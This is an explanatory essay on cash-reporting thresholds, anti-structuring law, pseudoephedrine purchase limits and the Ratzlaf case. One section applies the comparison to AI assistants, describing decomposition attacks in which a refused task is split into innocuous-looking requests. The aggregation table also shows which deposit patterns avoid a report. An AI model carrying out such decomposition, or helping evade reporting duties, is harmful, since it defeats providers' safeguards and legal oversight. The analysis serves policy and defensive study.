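# Anti-structuring rules and cumulative purchase limits as defenses against decomposed requests

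## Why thresholds invite splitting

Anti-structuring rules prohibit dividing a transaction into smaller ones to stay below a threshold that triggers a legal duty. Cumulative purchase limits cap how much of a product one person may buy over a period, however many purchases they make. American law uses anti-structuring rules to keep people from evading the reports banks must send the government on large cash transactions, and purchase limits to restrict sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, from which illegal laboratories can make methamphetamine. Companies that run AI assistants now face a similar problem, because a user who expects an assistant to refuse a harmful task can break it into harmless-looking parts and ask for them one at a time.

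A threshold is the amount above which a rule requires a report, a check or a refusal. Near a threshold, a tiny change in what someone does makes a large change in the consequences. The tax economist Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, calls such a jump a notch. One of his examples is Jerusalem's property tax. In one zone of the city in 2010, the yearly rate was 40.68 shekels per square meter for apartments of up to 120 square meters and 54.70 shekels for larger ones. The higher rate applied to the whole floor area, so crossing the line added about 1,682 shekels to the bill. Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some people bought two adjacent apartments, each under 120 square meters, and knocked down the wall between them, which gave them one large home that was still taxed as two small ones.

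Suppose a rule applies only to amounts above L, and that being subject to it imposes a burden K on a person, in money, trouble or risk of discovery. A total of S can be split into n parts that each stay within the threshold, where n is S divided by L, rounded up. If each extra part adds a burden of v, splitting is worthwhile whenever (n − 1)v is less than K. With $27,000 in cash and a threshold of $10,000, n is 3, so avoiding the rule takes two more trips to the bank. Someone who merely dislikes forms may not bother, but someone with drug money to hide would make many more trips than that.

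People can also respond to a threshold by doing less. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) models firms that are exempt from regulation if their output stays below a set quantity. Some firms cut production to qualify. Each unit they make then does more harm, but they make fewer units, so raising the exemption can leave society better or worse off. Splitting has no offsetting reduction, because the whole $27,000 still reaches the bank.

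### Cash and cold medicine

The US cash rule comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering and other financial crime. Banks, casinos and money services businesses (such as firms that exchange or transmit money) must file a currency transaction report, or CTR, when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Treasury set the figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation; the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880. Filing a CTR does not imply wrongdoing or stop the transaction. Institutions file a separate, confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect unlawful activity, including when a customer seems to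 have split cash transactions to avoid a CTR.

A sale of pseudoephedrine that would exceed the legal limit may not happen at all. Americans could once buy the medicine easily and without a prescription, as Pharmacy Times' *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 Takes Aim at Drug Crisis* (2022) recounts. That act, which took effect in March 2006, limits how much a shop may sell to one person in a day to 3.6 grams and how much a person may buy in 30 days to 9 grams. It also makes sellers keep records of most sales, as the Drug Enforcement Administration's rule carrying out the act, *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), explains. People who wanted more got around the daily limit by going from pharmacy to pharmacy and buying the legal amount at each. U.S. Pharmacist's *Pseudoephedrine* gives this practice as the reason methamphetamine remained unexpectedly available.

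### What the lines are for

If a threshold makes it clear exactly how to avoid a rule, a regulator might do better to apply the rule to everything. Slemrod's analysis finds notches inferior to smoother designs unless the notches save administrative cost or make the rule easier to understand. A smoother design is sometimes possible. In 2010, for example, a gradual phaseout replaced the abrupt income cutoff for a US tax credit for first-time home buyers. But a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a bank files a report or a pharmacist hands over a box, can't be phased in.

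For cash reports, the choice is largely about where to set the threshold, and cost is a major factor. Kaplow notes that governments often justify exempting small firms on the grounds that some compliance costs are the same whatever a firm's size. His model also shows that higher compliance costs do not automatically justify a higher exemption, because those costs discourage some harmful production too. Institutions file the same CTR form for $11,000 as for $1 million, and they filed 20.9 million CTRs in fiscal year 2023. GAO calculated from FinCEN's figures that each costs the filer about $3.40, while several bank and credit union representatives put the cost at $10 to $81. A $20,000 threshold would have cut that year's filings by 65 percent.

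A threshold also protects the privacy of customers whose transactions fall below it and spares them a delay at the counter. A CTR includes a person's name, address and taxpayer number, and Department of Homeland Security officials told GAO that the reports largely reflect lawful activity. Most of the think tank and privacy group representatives whom GAO interviewed opposed collecting such information, and two warned that reports on legitimate transactions could build up into a vast surveillance database. In fiscal year 2023, law enforcement agencies opened or downloaded less than 3 percent of the CTRs filed over the previous decade.

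Lowering a reporting threshold moves the incentive to split down to smaller sums. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered certain money services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $200 or more, and in September it raised the threshold to $1,000 (*Deadline Quickly Approaching for Newly Covered MSBs*, a 2025 client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig). The trade press article *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold* says the change was meant to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses". In the current version, *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), FinCEN already anticipates that people will split sums to stay under $1,000. These businesses do not have to file suspicious activity reports on amounts below $2,000, so FinCEN encourages them to report such evasion voluntarily.

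Most law enforcement agencies nonetheless want to keep the $10,000 threshold. One reason, which many officials gave GAO, is that the reporting rule pushes criminals into behavior that is easier to notice, including splitting. On this view, a threshold that people try to evade is still useful if someone is watching for the evasion. In each fiscal year from 2019 through 2023, financial institutions noted more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in SARs. The Treasury, however, is leaning toward change. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report, along with some allowance for how long a bank has known its customer.

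### Structuring and smurfing

Writers often confuse structuring with smurfing. Structuring means arranging transactions to evade a reporting requirement. The definition quoted in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) requires that purpose but is otherwise broad, covering cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, by a person acting alone or with others. Smurfing means splitting a total among several people so that each stays under the threshold or limit. U.S. Pharmacist applies the term more loosely to anyone who goes to many pharmacies, but the narrower sense is worth keeping because splitting a total among people creates a separate difficulty, since the pieces are under many names instead of a lone structurer's one.

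Smurfing and structuring can overlap. Five friends who each deposit $9,000 of one person's money to avoid a CTR are doing both. If they each buy a legal quantity of cold medicine for the same laboratory instead, they are only smurfing, because they are avoiding a purchase limit rather than a report.

### Four answers to splitting

Regulators have responded to splitting in four ways: they add the pieces together, forbid deliberate splitting, cap each person's total, or search records for suspicious patterns. These methods differ most in what someone must know to use them. Suppose a chain of hardware stores must record the name and purpose of anyone who buys more than 10 liters of a solvent in one sale. Mara wants to buy 27 liters without being recorded. She buys 9 liters on Monday morning, 9 more at another branch that afternoon, and the last 9 on Tuesday. A house painter also buys 9 liters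 every morning, because a day's work uses that much.

Aggregation treats several acts as one when deciding whether a threshold has been crossed. It needs a window, the period over which the acts count together. With a window of one day, Mara's Monday purchases come to 18 liters and the chain must record them, but her 9 liters on Tuesday are counted separately and go unrecorded. The chain's branches have to share information about who bought and when, but they don't need to know why. The painter never buys more than 9 liters in a day and has no trouble, but Mara wouldn't either if she came once a day. The Treasury added aggregation to the cash rule in 1987 to counter structuring. To add up small transactions, a bank must know who made them, and three banks told GAO that they collect personal information on cash transactions well below $10,000 in case a later one brings the total over the threshold.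 Aggregation therefore removes some of the privacy that the threshold was supposed to protect.

A ban on purposeful splitting covers all three of Mara's purchases, regardless of the time window, because she divided them to avoid the record. The painter can legally buy the same quantities, so the ban depends on intent, which a till cannot measure. An investigator might find evidence of intent in a message to a friend or a question to the cashier about where the threshold is, but the quantities alone would not settle it. Similarly, under FinCEN's guidance, cash transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a SAR. A ban also leaves the solvent in Mara's garage, because it works only through fear of punishment, which comes after the purchases.

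A cumulative limit applies regardless of the buyer's purpose. If nobody may buy more than 20 liters in 30 days, the till blocks Mara's purchase on Tuesday because it would bring her total to 27 liters. It blocks the painter's purchase on the third morning for the same reason. To enforce the limit, the seller needs a reliable identity for each buyer and a running total that covers every shop where the buyer might go. With both, the seller can apply the rule mechanically and stop the sale before it happens. Mara can still get around the limit by sending her brother for the last can. He shows his own identity card, and the till accepts the sale because his total is only 9 liters.

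Pattern detection could still catch the pair, because it compares behavior with what is normal and does not depend on any single total. If most customers buy a liter or two a few times a year, three purchases of 9 liters in two days stand out, and more so if the brother pays with Mara's card. The painter's purchases also stand out until someone learns his trade. AUSTRAC's *Reporting structuring*, guidance from Australia's financial intelligence agency, describes a similar case. A bank customer deposits A$4,000 and A$7,000 in cash on one day. The next day, she buys a bank check with A$6,500 in cash and deposits another A$9,000. The bank reviews her earlier transactions and finds that her income comes mainly from social security payments. It makes further checks and reports its suspicion. The same sums might be consistent with the income of a shopkeeper banking a weekend's takings. This kind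 of detection requires a good picture of ordinary behavior, and its results are a reason to look further, well short of proof.

### Decomposed requests

A decomposed request is a task that an AI assistant would refuse as a whole, submitted as parts that each look acceptable. For example, a school might set up an assistant and instruct it not to write pupils' essays. A pupil asks for an outline on the causes of the First World War, then a sample opening, then a paragraph on the alliances, and so on until the pupil only has to paste the pieces together. Each request looks acceptable because many honest pupils ask for an outline or for help with one paragraph, but the combined answers make an essay.

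*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who splits a forbidden task into requests that ordinary users also make, submits them separately and combines the answers elsewhere. According to the paper, most AI services judge each request on its own. Judging single requests more accurately would not help, because an attacker and an innocent user can send the same request. The service has to consider requests together. It will miss an attack if it fails to connect the attacker's requests, and it will block innocent users if it groups unrelated people together and their combined requests look like an attack.

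Splitting requests closely resembles splitting cash deposits or cold medicine purchases, but requests have no natural unit that can be added up like dollars or grams. Sun and colleagues get around this by listing the separate pieces of functionality that a task requires and counting the task as complete once one party has received them all. This works for tasks that someone has listed in advance. Splitting requests also takes far less effort: v, which was a trip across town in the earlier arithmetic, is now a few seconds of typing. A smurfing ring needs a real person at each till, while one person may be able to open several accounts that the provider cannot connect.

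Which of the four answers could work for an AI assistant depends on what its provider knows. The provider has the text of each request and the account that sent it, but it usually does not know the user's purpose, what other accounts the user may hold, or where the assistant's output ends up.

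## Which cash transactions are counted as one

A bank must add cash transactions together only when they meet five conditions, according to *Aggregation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Each condition offers a way to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR). The transactions must take place at the same institution, including all its U.S. branches, and on the same business day. They must go in the same direction, because the bank totals cash paid in and cash paid out separately. They must be by or on behalf of the same person, and the bank must know this. If the total exceeds $10,000, the bank treats the transactions as one and files a CTR.

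Suppose Dana has $11,000 in cash, in bundles of $6,000 and $5,000. Whether her bank files a report depends on what she does with the bundles, even if the bank knows she made every transaction.

| What Dana does | What the bank counts | CTR? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits the bundles at two branches on Tuesday | $11,000 in | Yes |
| Deposits one on Tuesday and one on Wednesday | $6,000 in, then $5,000 in | No |
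| Deposits one on Saturday and one on Monday | $11,000 in, all on Monday | Yes |
| Deposits them at two different banks on Tuesday | $6,000 in at one, $5,000 in at the other | No |
| Deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 on Tuesday | $6,000 in and $5,000 out | No |
| Deposits $6,000 in her account and $5,000 in her brother's on Tuesday | $11,000 in | Yes |

Dana commits a crime if she chooses one of the unreported routes in order to avoid the report, but the aggregation rule alone won't alert anyone to it.

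### What each condition leaves out

Deposits at different banks stay separate because neither bank can see the other's records. Combining them would require collecting every bank's small cash transactions in one place. When GAO asked representatives of 13 banks and credit unions which alternative to the present system would reduce their burden most, six preferred to report all cash transactions directly to FinCEN without filing a CTR, and the other seven wanted to abolish CTRs and rely on SARs. Bank and credit union representatives said the most burdensome work was reviewing reports before filing, doing research and collecting customers' details, and direct reporting might remove some of this work. It would also let FinCEN add up a person's deposits across banks, and there would be no threshold to stay under. But the government would then hold a record of every cash deposit and withdrawal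 in the country, a much larger version of the database that privacy groups already fear.

The one-day window can cover more than one calendar day because it is measured in business days. BankersOnline's *Bank Secrecy Basics, Part 6 Multiple Transactions*, a guide for bank staff, defines a business day as the day on which a bank routinely posts transactions to accounts. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count on the next business day, so Dana's Saturday deposit is added to her Monday one. A shop that deposits $4,000 on each of Saturday, Sunday and Monday will therefore appear in a CTR, while someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday will not.

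A longer window would catch the second person, but it would also catch many shops. With a 30-day window and the same $10,000 threshold, any business that deposited more than about $333 a day in cash on average would cross the threshold. A separate, higher threshold for monthly totals would spare most small businesses, but banks would have to keep a running total for each customer, and people could still split their deposits across banks.

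Adding deposits to withdrawals would take a bank little extra work, since it already has both totals. A person can deposit $8,000 and withdraw $8,000 in cash on the same day without a report, although the two transactions total $16,000. But adding the two would also produce reports on people who had done nothing unusual. Someone who withdrew $6,000 to buy a used car, spent less than planned, and deposited the remaining $5,000 would be reported for $11,000 in cash transactions.

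The words "by or on behalf of" cover both the person who makes the transaction, whom GAO calls the conductor, and the person whose money it is, the beneficiary. Dana's deposits into her own and her brother's accounts count together because she is the conductor of both. If two waiters each deposit part of a restaurant's takings, their deposits count together because the restaurant is the beneficiary of both. Spreading cash over several accounts doesn't avoid the rule. In an old ruling on a customer with several accounts, FinCEN started from the same test of whether the bank knows that the deposits are by or on behalf of one person.

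Many financial institutions told GAO that adding up transactions by conductor was a key difficulty. The conductor, the person at the counter, is often an employee carrying someone else's money and may not be a customer of the bank. When a waiter deposits $6,000 in the morning, the teller can't tell whether he will return with $5,000 more in the afternoon. Representatives of two banks suggested adding up transactions by beneficiary alone. Banks could then collect fewer names, but they would no longer add up the deposits of a courier who spreads cash across the accounts of several unrelated people.

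### What the bank has to know

If Dana gives one bundle to each of two friends, who deposit the money in their own accounts at her bank, both deposits are made on her behalf. The bank must add them together if it knows this, but it probably doesn't. So smurfing defeats aggregation in practice, even though the rule's wording covers it.

An institution can know about a set of transactions even if no single employee or agent knows about all of them. In FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, a ruling on a business that worked through agents, two agents had each handled a transaction without knowing about the other's. The business knew about both, so it had to file a report. The separate, more detailed rule for casinos, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, treats a casino as knowing whatever its employees learn in the course of their work, including what they learn by examining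 its books and logs.

In 1990 the Treasury proposed requiring banks with more than $100 million in deposits to run systems to add up each accountholder's cash transactions. Currency exchangers, check cashers and money transmitters of any size would have had to do the same for their customers. The Treasury dropped the plan in 1994, partly because of the cost to institutions without automated systems (Treasury Department, *Withdrawal of Proposed Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations*, 1994). An advisory group of industry and government representatives had argued that the money would be better spent on detecting suspicious transactions and knowing customers, and the Treasury agreed.

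Many institutions had already installed such systems, some because they expected the rule and others because the systems saved money. CTRs that combined several transactions rose from 51 percent of all CTRs in 1990 to 70 percent in 1993, which the Treasury credited to automation and greater awareness of the law. The figures show that banks were combining more transactions, but not how many of those came from people trying to avoid a report, since a busy restaurant that sends an employee to the bank twice a day produces the same kind of CTR.

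Banks still disagree about how much they need to know about who conducts a cash transaction. Some banks that GAO interviewed recorded the conductor of every one. One large bank did so starting at $500 and said it often collected information it never needed. Three other large banks collected nothing about the conductors of transactions below $10,000. FinCEN lets a bank tick an "aggregate transactions" box instead of naming the conductors if it identified none of them, each transaction was below the reporting threshold, and at least one went through a teller. Whether a courier's visits are linked and reported might therefore depend on the bank.

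Casinos have particular trouble linking a customer's cash transactions, because many gamblers are not members of a loyalty scheme and staff sometimes have to use surveillance to work out who exchanged what. Industry representatives told GAO that reviewing and aggregating one day's currency transaction reports usually takes 7 to 12 hours, and up to two days at peak periods.

Combining more transactions doesn't always give investigators a better report. One large bank described CTRs with more than 750 parties, and officials at two federal bodies said that large consolidated reports can combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. Agencies accessed 52 percent of the CTRs with more than 50 parties in fiscal year 2023, compared with 2.3 percent of those with one to five. GAO warns against treating that difference as a sign of usefulness, because a report with hundreds of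 names will turn up in more searches.

### Lowering the threshold

A regulator can also respond to splitting by lowering the reporting threshold below the size of the split transactions. FinCEN has done this near the Mexican border with geographic targeting orders, which impose extra reporting in a named area for up to 180 days unless renewed. The first order set the threshold at $200 and covered 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas. After businesses challenged it, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). The replacement order raised the threshold to $1,000 and also covered two counties in Arizona, as Greenberg Traurig noted.

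The next version of the order, described in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), covered parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas from March to early September 2026. The current order, in effect from September 3, 2026, until March 1, 2027, drops Arizona and California and covers ZIP codes in five Texas counties and three New Mexico counties. Money services businesses there must verify the customer's identity and file a CTR within 30 days for cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000, inclusive. The ordinary rule applies to larger transactions. FinCEN tells businesses to ignore any warning from the filing system that the amount is too small to report. Some Texas businesses are exempt while court injunctions protect them.

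The order blocks one way of splitting transactions but leaves several others. Someone with $9,000 to exchange could go to a business outside the listed ZIP codes, or deposit the money at a bank, which the order does not cover. The order applies to each transaction of $1,000 or more but has no rule for adding up smaller ones, and the general aggregation rule applies only to totals above $10,000. As worded, the order appears to miss two $600 exchanges by the same person on the same day. This may be one reason FinCEN asks businesses to report evasion voluntarily.

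A proposal to lower a different threshold failed in November 2026. Since 1995, financial institutions have had to keep records on transfers of $3,000 or more, and a companion measure, the Travel Rule, requires them to pass information about the sender along with the money. In *Threshold for the Requirement To Collect, Retain, and Transmit Information on Funds Transfers* (2020), the Federal Reserve Board and FinCEN proposed lowering this threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad. They said people were using small cross-border transfers for terrorist financing and drug trafficking, and that records of these transfers would help investigators.

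Lowering a threshold can make splitting more tedious but also harder to spot. To stay below $250, splitters would have had to send many more transfers, each much smaller. In *Proposal to Revise Recordkeeping and Travel Rule Requirements Poses Implementation Challenges*, the consultancy K2 Integrity pointed out that smaller transfers are harder to distinguish from ordinary remittances. A series of $2,900 transfers from a low-paid worker looks odd, but plenty of people send $240 home every week or two.

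EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters said the change would burden small institutions and push remittance senders toward services with less oversight. Others argued that inflation since 1995 justified a higher threshold. The agencies withdrew the proposal on November 9, citing the time that had passed and changes in cryptocurrency markets and the law. The threshold remains at $3,000.

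### Raising the threshold

The main argument for raising the $10,000 threshold is that most of the reports go unused. Financial institutions filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 through 2023, and GAO found that law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's search portal. Even after nine years, agencies had accessed only 7.6 percent of the 2014 reports through the portal. Filings fell slightly to 20.5 million in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

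Access is an imperfect measure of use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or see what she needs on the search results page without opening a report. The portal figure also leaves out the internal systems of agencies that download the data in bulk, although GAO's figure of less than 3 percent for fiscal year 2023 includes the systems GAO could measure.

Agencies nonetheless value the reports. GAO surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access, and 60 percent responded. It estimated that 96 percent had used CTRs in the previous three years and 91 percent considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. A low rate of access is partly to be expected, because agencies use CTRs mainly as a database to search once they have a suspect, and nobody knows in advance which of 20 million reports will be relevant to a future case.

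It is hard to say how much would be lost without currency transaction reports (CTRs). An estimated 64 percent of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports (SARs) instead with similar efficiency. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigation branch said that about 35 of its cases a year originated from CTRs. Few other agencies track results, so most of the evidence that CTRs are valuable is the opinion of agencies that don't pay for the filing.

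Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Few of the 13 banks and credit unions asked for exactly that. Six suggested a minimum between $15,000 and $30,000, and two wanted $100,000 or more. A higher threshold would also make splitting easier. At $20,000, a person with $27,000 to hide would need one extra trip to the bank instead of the current two. At the inflation-adjusted threshold of about $73,000, the person would need none.

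An estimated 76 percent of agencies said that a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime, and about half thought a lower one would help. Tax investigators said a higher threshold would leave them fewer leads, and that a currency transaction report (CTR) may identify the person who deposited cash for a business when the bank's own records do not. Homeland Security investigators worried that a higher threshold would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold, which matters in money laundering cases.

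GAO's figures suggest that transaction size is a poor guide to whether a report will be useful. In fiscal year 2023, agencies accessed 3.4 percent of the decade's CTRs for more than $50,000 and 2.2 percent of the smaller ones. Because small reports are so numerous, those for $20,000 or less made up more than half of the reports agencies accessed. A $20,000 threshold would have saved a lot of paperwork, but it would also have eliminated those reports.

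The kind of business seems to matter more. Agencies accessed nearly 10 percent of recent CTRs from money services businesses, compared with less than 3 percent of those from banks and similar institutions. They accessed 1.5 percent of reports involving gas stations. This favors exempting low-risk customers over raising the threshold for everyone. Banks can already exempt some businesses, but several large and regional banks told GAO that doing so takes more time and carries more compliance risk than filing the reports. Smaller banks said that few of their customers qualify. Officials from three federal investigative agencies supported exempting more cash businesses that banks consider low-risk, such as well-established restaurants.

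GAO recommended that FinCEN analyze which reports agencies rarely access, then reduce the number of unused reports by raising the threshold, widening the exemptions or other means. It also recommended that FinCEN simplify the aggregation requirements, cut fields from the form and measure how useful CTRs are. FinCEN agreed with all of these recommendations. The tax investigators disputed the suggestion that a higher threshold would do no harm, and the access figures for small reports partly support their view.

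### Treasury's plans at the end of 2026

Congress told the Treasury to review the threshold and report by January 2022, but the department had not done so as of July 2024. The regulation still set the threshold at $10,000 in August 2026. The following month, Secretary Bessent spoke about higher thresholds and an allowance for long-standing customers.

Regulators already make a similar allowance for transfers of $3,000 or more. The bank must verify the identity of anyone who orders one in person, except an established customer. The border order, however, forbids businesses to write "known customer" on a report instead of the details of an identity document.

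An allowance for long-standing customers would be easy to apply, because banks know when each account was opened. It could spare a restaurant that has banked its takings at the same branch for 20 years, and whose reports investigators seldom read. It would not help an equally honest restaurant that opened last month, or recent immigrants and others who are new to banking. It would also make old accounts more valuable to launderers, who could pay long-standing customers to deposit cash for them. The bank would have to add those deposits together if it knew whose money it was, but it could not learn that from how long a customer had banked there.

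## Structuring as a crime of purpose

Although a bank doesn't add Dana's $6,000 on Tuesday to her $5,000 on Wednesday, she commits a federal crime if she splits the money to avoid a CTR. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it illegal, for the purpose of evading a cash report, to cause a bank to leave a required report unfiled, to cause it to file one with an important omission or false statement, or to structure a transaction. It also covers attempts and helping someone else to structure. Dana can therefore break the law even if her plan fails, for example if she takes the bundles to two branches on the same day, not realizing that the bank will add them up and file a report.

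Congress later extended the ban to the cash reports that businesses such as car dealers must file, and to the declarations that travelers must make when they carry more than $10,000 into or out of the country. Since 2001 the ban has also covered reports under geographic targeting orders. A customer near the Mexican border therefore commits a crime if she splits a $1,200 exchange into two of $600 to avoid a report.

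The basic penalty for structuring is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The maximum prison term rises to ten years, and the maximum fine doubles, if the person was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

The Department of the Treasury added a definition of structuring to its regulations in 1989. The current version is in the eCFR's *General definitions*. Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring* reproduces the passage under which transactions can count as structuring even if they never exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day. Someone who divides $30,000 into ten deposits of $3,000, each at a different bank in a different week, is structuring if the purpose is to prevent a report, but a market trader who earns $3,000 a week and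 banks it wherever is convenient is not.

### How splitting became a crime

The Treasury could have required customers as well as banks to file reports, but it chose not to, so until 1986 no rule written for customers barred them from splitting deposits. Prosecutors relied on general laws against concealing facts from a federal agency and against causing someone else to commit an offense. Justice Harry Blackmun reviewed the results in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994). In 1983 one appeals court upheld this approach against a man who had used about $185,200 in cash to buy some 21 cashier's checks (checks a bank issues against its own funds). Each was for less than $10,000, and he used false names for some of them. Three appeals court decisions in 1985 and 1986 went against the prosecutors, finding either that the law imposed no duty not to structure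 or that only limited forms of structuring were criminal.

Congress sided with the prosecutors in October 1986 by creating a new offense. It was responding to the laundering of drug money through split transactions, according to *Structuring*, part of a U.S. Department of Justice manual for federal prosecutors. In a Senate committee's example of the offense, a person with $18,000 in cash buys two cashier's checks for $9,000 each, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank will file a report. The committee said that someone who did this "for any other reasons" would not be liable, nor would someone who split $2,000 into four transactions of $500, because $2,000 would not have required a report anyway.

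The Treasury then proposed making banks tell their cash customers about the offense, but it withdrew the proposal in 1989. A customer could therefore learn from a teller that the bank reported transactions above $10,000 without learning that it was illegal to split a deposit to avoid the report. Waldemar Ratzlaf said this had happened to him.

### The Ratzlaf case

On October 20, 1988, Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino, and the casino gave him a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash and said he didn't want any written report of the payment. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the full amount without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to local banks.

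The banks told Ratzlaf that they had to file reports too. He and his wife went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for $9,500 each. At some banks they tried to buy two checks, one each, but canceled when the staff said this would require a report. He paid the casino $76,000 in checks that day. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more checks for him, which made the scheme smurfing as well as structuring. The government never claimed that the cash came from crime.

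A jury convicted Ratzlaf, and he received a fine and a prison sentence. He admitted splitting the transactions to avoid the reports but argued that he hadn't known this was illegal. At the time, section 5324 banned structuring, but a separate section set the punishment and applied it only to a person "willfully violating" the ban. The trial judge had told the jury that the government did not have to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful.

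The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four in January 1994. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the ban already required a purpose of evading the reports, so Congress had no reason to include "willfully" if it meant only that. Appeals courts had read the same word in related rules on cash reports as requiring an intent to disobey the law. Ginsburg thought it should have the same meaning for structuring, and that any remaining doubt about its meaning should favor the defendant.

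The government replied that people who structure already have a bad enough purpose, because they deliberately keep information from the authorities. Ginsburg answered that some people might do so for understandable reasons. A small business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the chance of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also pointed out that the law often lets people deliberately stay below a threshold. In the 1860s, checks for $20 or more needed a two-cent stamp, and the Court had accepted that a person could avoid the tax by writing two checks for $10.

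Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, said that "willfully" usually means that a person knows what he is doing, not that he knows it is illegal. He argued that someone who splits cash to avoid a report can't complain of a lack of warning, because he must already know that the government regulates large cash transactions. Blackmun also rejected the comparison with taxes. Legal ways to pay less are an accepted part of the tax system, and the government still collects revenue when people use them, whereas evading a cash report deprives the government of the information it wanted. He predicted that the ruling would make prosecution "difficult or impossible in most cases".

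Ginsburg doubted this, since juries can infer what a defendant knew from what he did. In the short run, Blackmun was closer to the truth. According to the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not looked for evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal. The ruling also applied retroactively, and many people already convicted by juries filed petitions with the courts.

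### What prosecutors must prove now

Congress changed the law within nine months. From September 23, 1994, section 5324 had its own penalties, which do not mention willfulness. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* explains that, under the new wording, prosecutors have to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the reports.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), says the government must show that a person structured transactions, knew that financial institutions had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade the reports. Someone who has never heard of the reports therefore can't commit the offense. The government does not have to show that the money came from crime or that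 the person knew structuring was illegal. Ratzlaf would have no defense today, because a person who intends to evade the reports can be guilty even if they honestly believe that staying under $10,000 is allowed.

### Should it be a crime to split lawful money?

The argument for punishing people who split lawful money starts from the government's need for records of everyone's large cash transactions, because a teller can't tell which cash comes from crime. Reports on lawful businesses also have some value to the tax authorities, because they can reveal undeclared cash income. Investigators never look at the great majority of CTRs, and a report on honest earnings seems especially unlikely to help them, but that is a better reason to require fewer reports than to let customers choose which ones the bank files.

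The case for a ban also requires that splitting would undermine the reports if it were legal. Blackmun overstated the loss when he said that evasion completely deprives the government of the information, because a bank that notices the splitting can file a SAR, which may be more useful to an investigator than a routine CTR. But someone who divides cash among several banks may never do enough at any one to attract attention. A ban gives such people a reason not to try, although it is hard to know how much it deters them.

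A third premise is that people who split cash to evade a report are blameworthy even if they think it is legal. Ginsburg's examples count against this. The customer has no duty to report anything, and in other areas people may arrange their affairs to stay below a threshold. Blackmun replies that structurers know the government regulates cash, but this shows only that they had a reason to ask about the rules. A notice at the counter saying it is a crime to split cash to avoid a report would remove most of the difficulty, which makes the Treasury's 1989 decision hard to defend.

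Finally, the source of the money must not matter. Supporters can argue that if the government had to prove the money was dirty, the ban would be least useful when the splitting had worked, because the missing reports might have helped show where the money came from. The inspector general's auditors raised the main objection, which is that Congress created the reports to help find crime, not just to let the government enforce the reporting rules. On this view, if the money is lawful and its owner has paid tax on it, the only harm is a missing report.

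This last objection is a good reason to keep the penalty small, but a weaker reason to have none. If splitting lawful money carried no penalty, a launderer with a plausible cash business could split deposits with little risk of punishment. But a penalty in proportion to the harm would be far below five years in prison or the loss of all the money. The IRS's own procedures came closer to this. When owners admitted structuring and asked for leniency, the IRS started the penalty at 10 percent of the structured amount, then raised it for repeated or willful conduct and lowered it for factors such as a language barrier.

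### Three customers

If three people each deposit between $9,000 and $10,000 several times a month, a useful question is whether they would have made the same deposits without the reporting requirement.

A shop owner whose insurance covers no more than $9,500 in cash goes to the bank whenever her safe approaches that amount. She would do this without a reporting requirement, so she is not structuring, even if she knows about currency transaction reports (CTRs). Blackmun made a similar point about businesses with legitimate reasons for frequent deposits. Her insurance policy is good evidence of her purpose, provided that someone asks to see it before taking her money. Her position would be less clear if she told a friend that she was also glad to avoid the reports, because the statute does not say whether evasion must be a person's only purpose.

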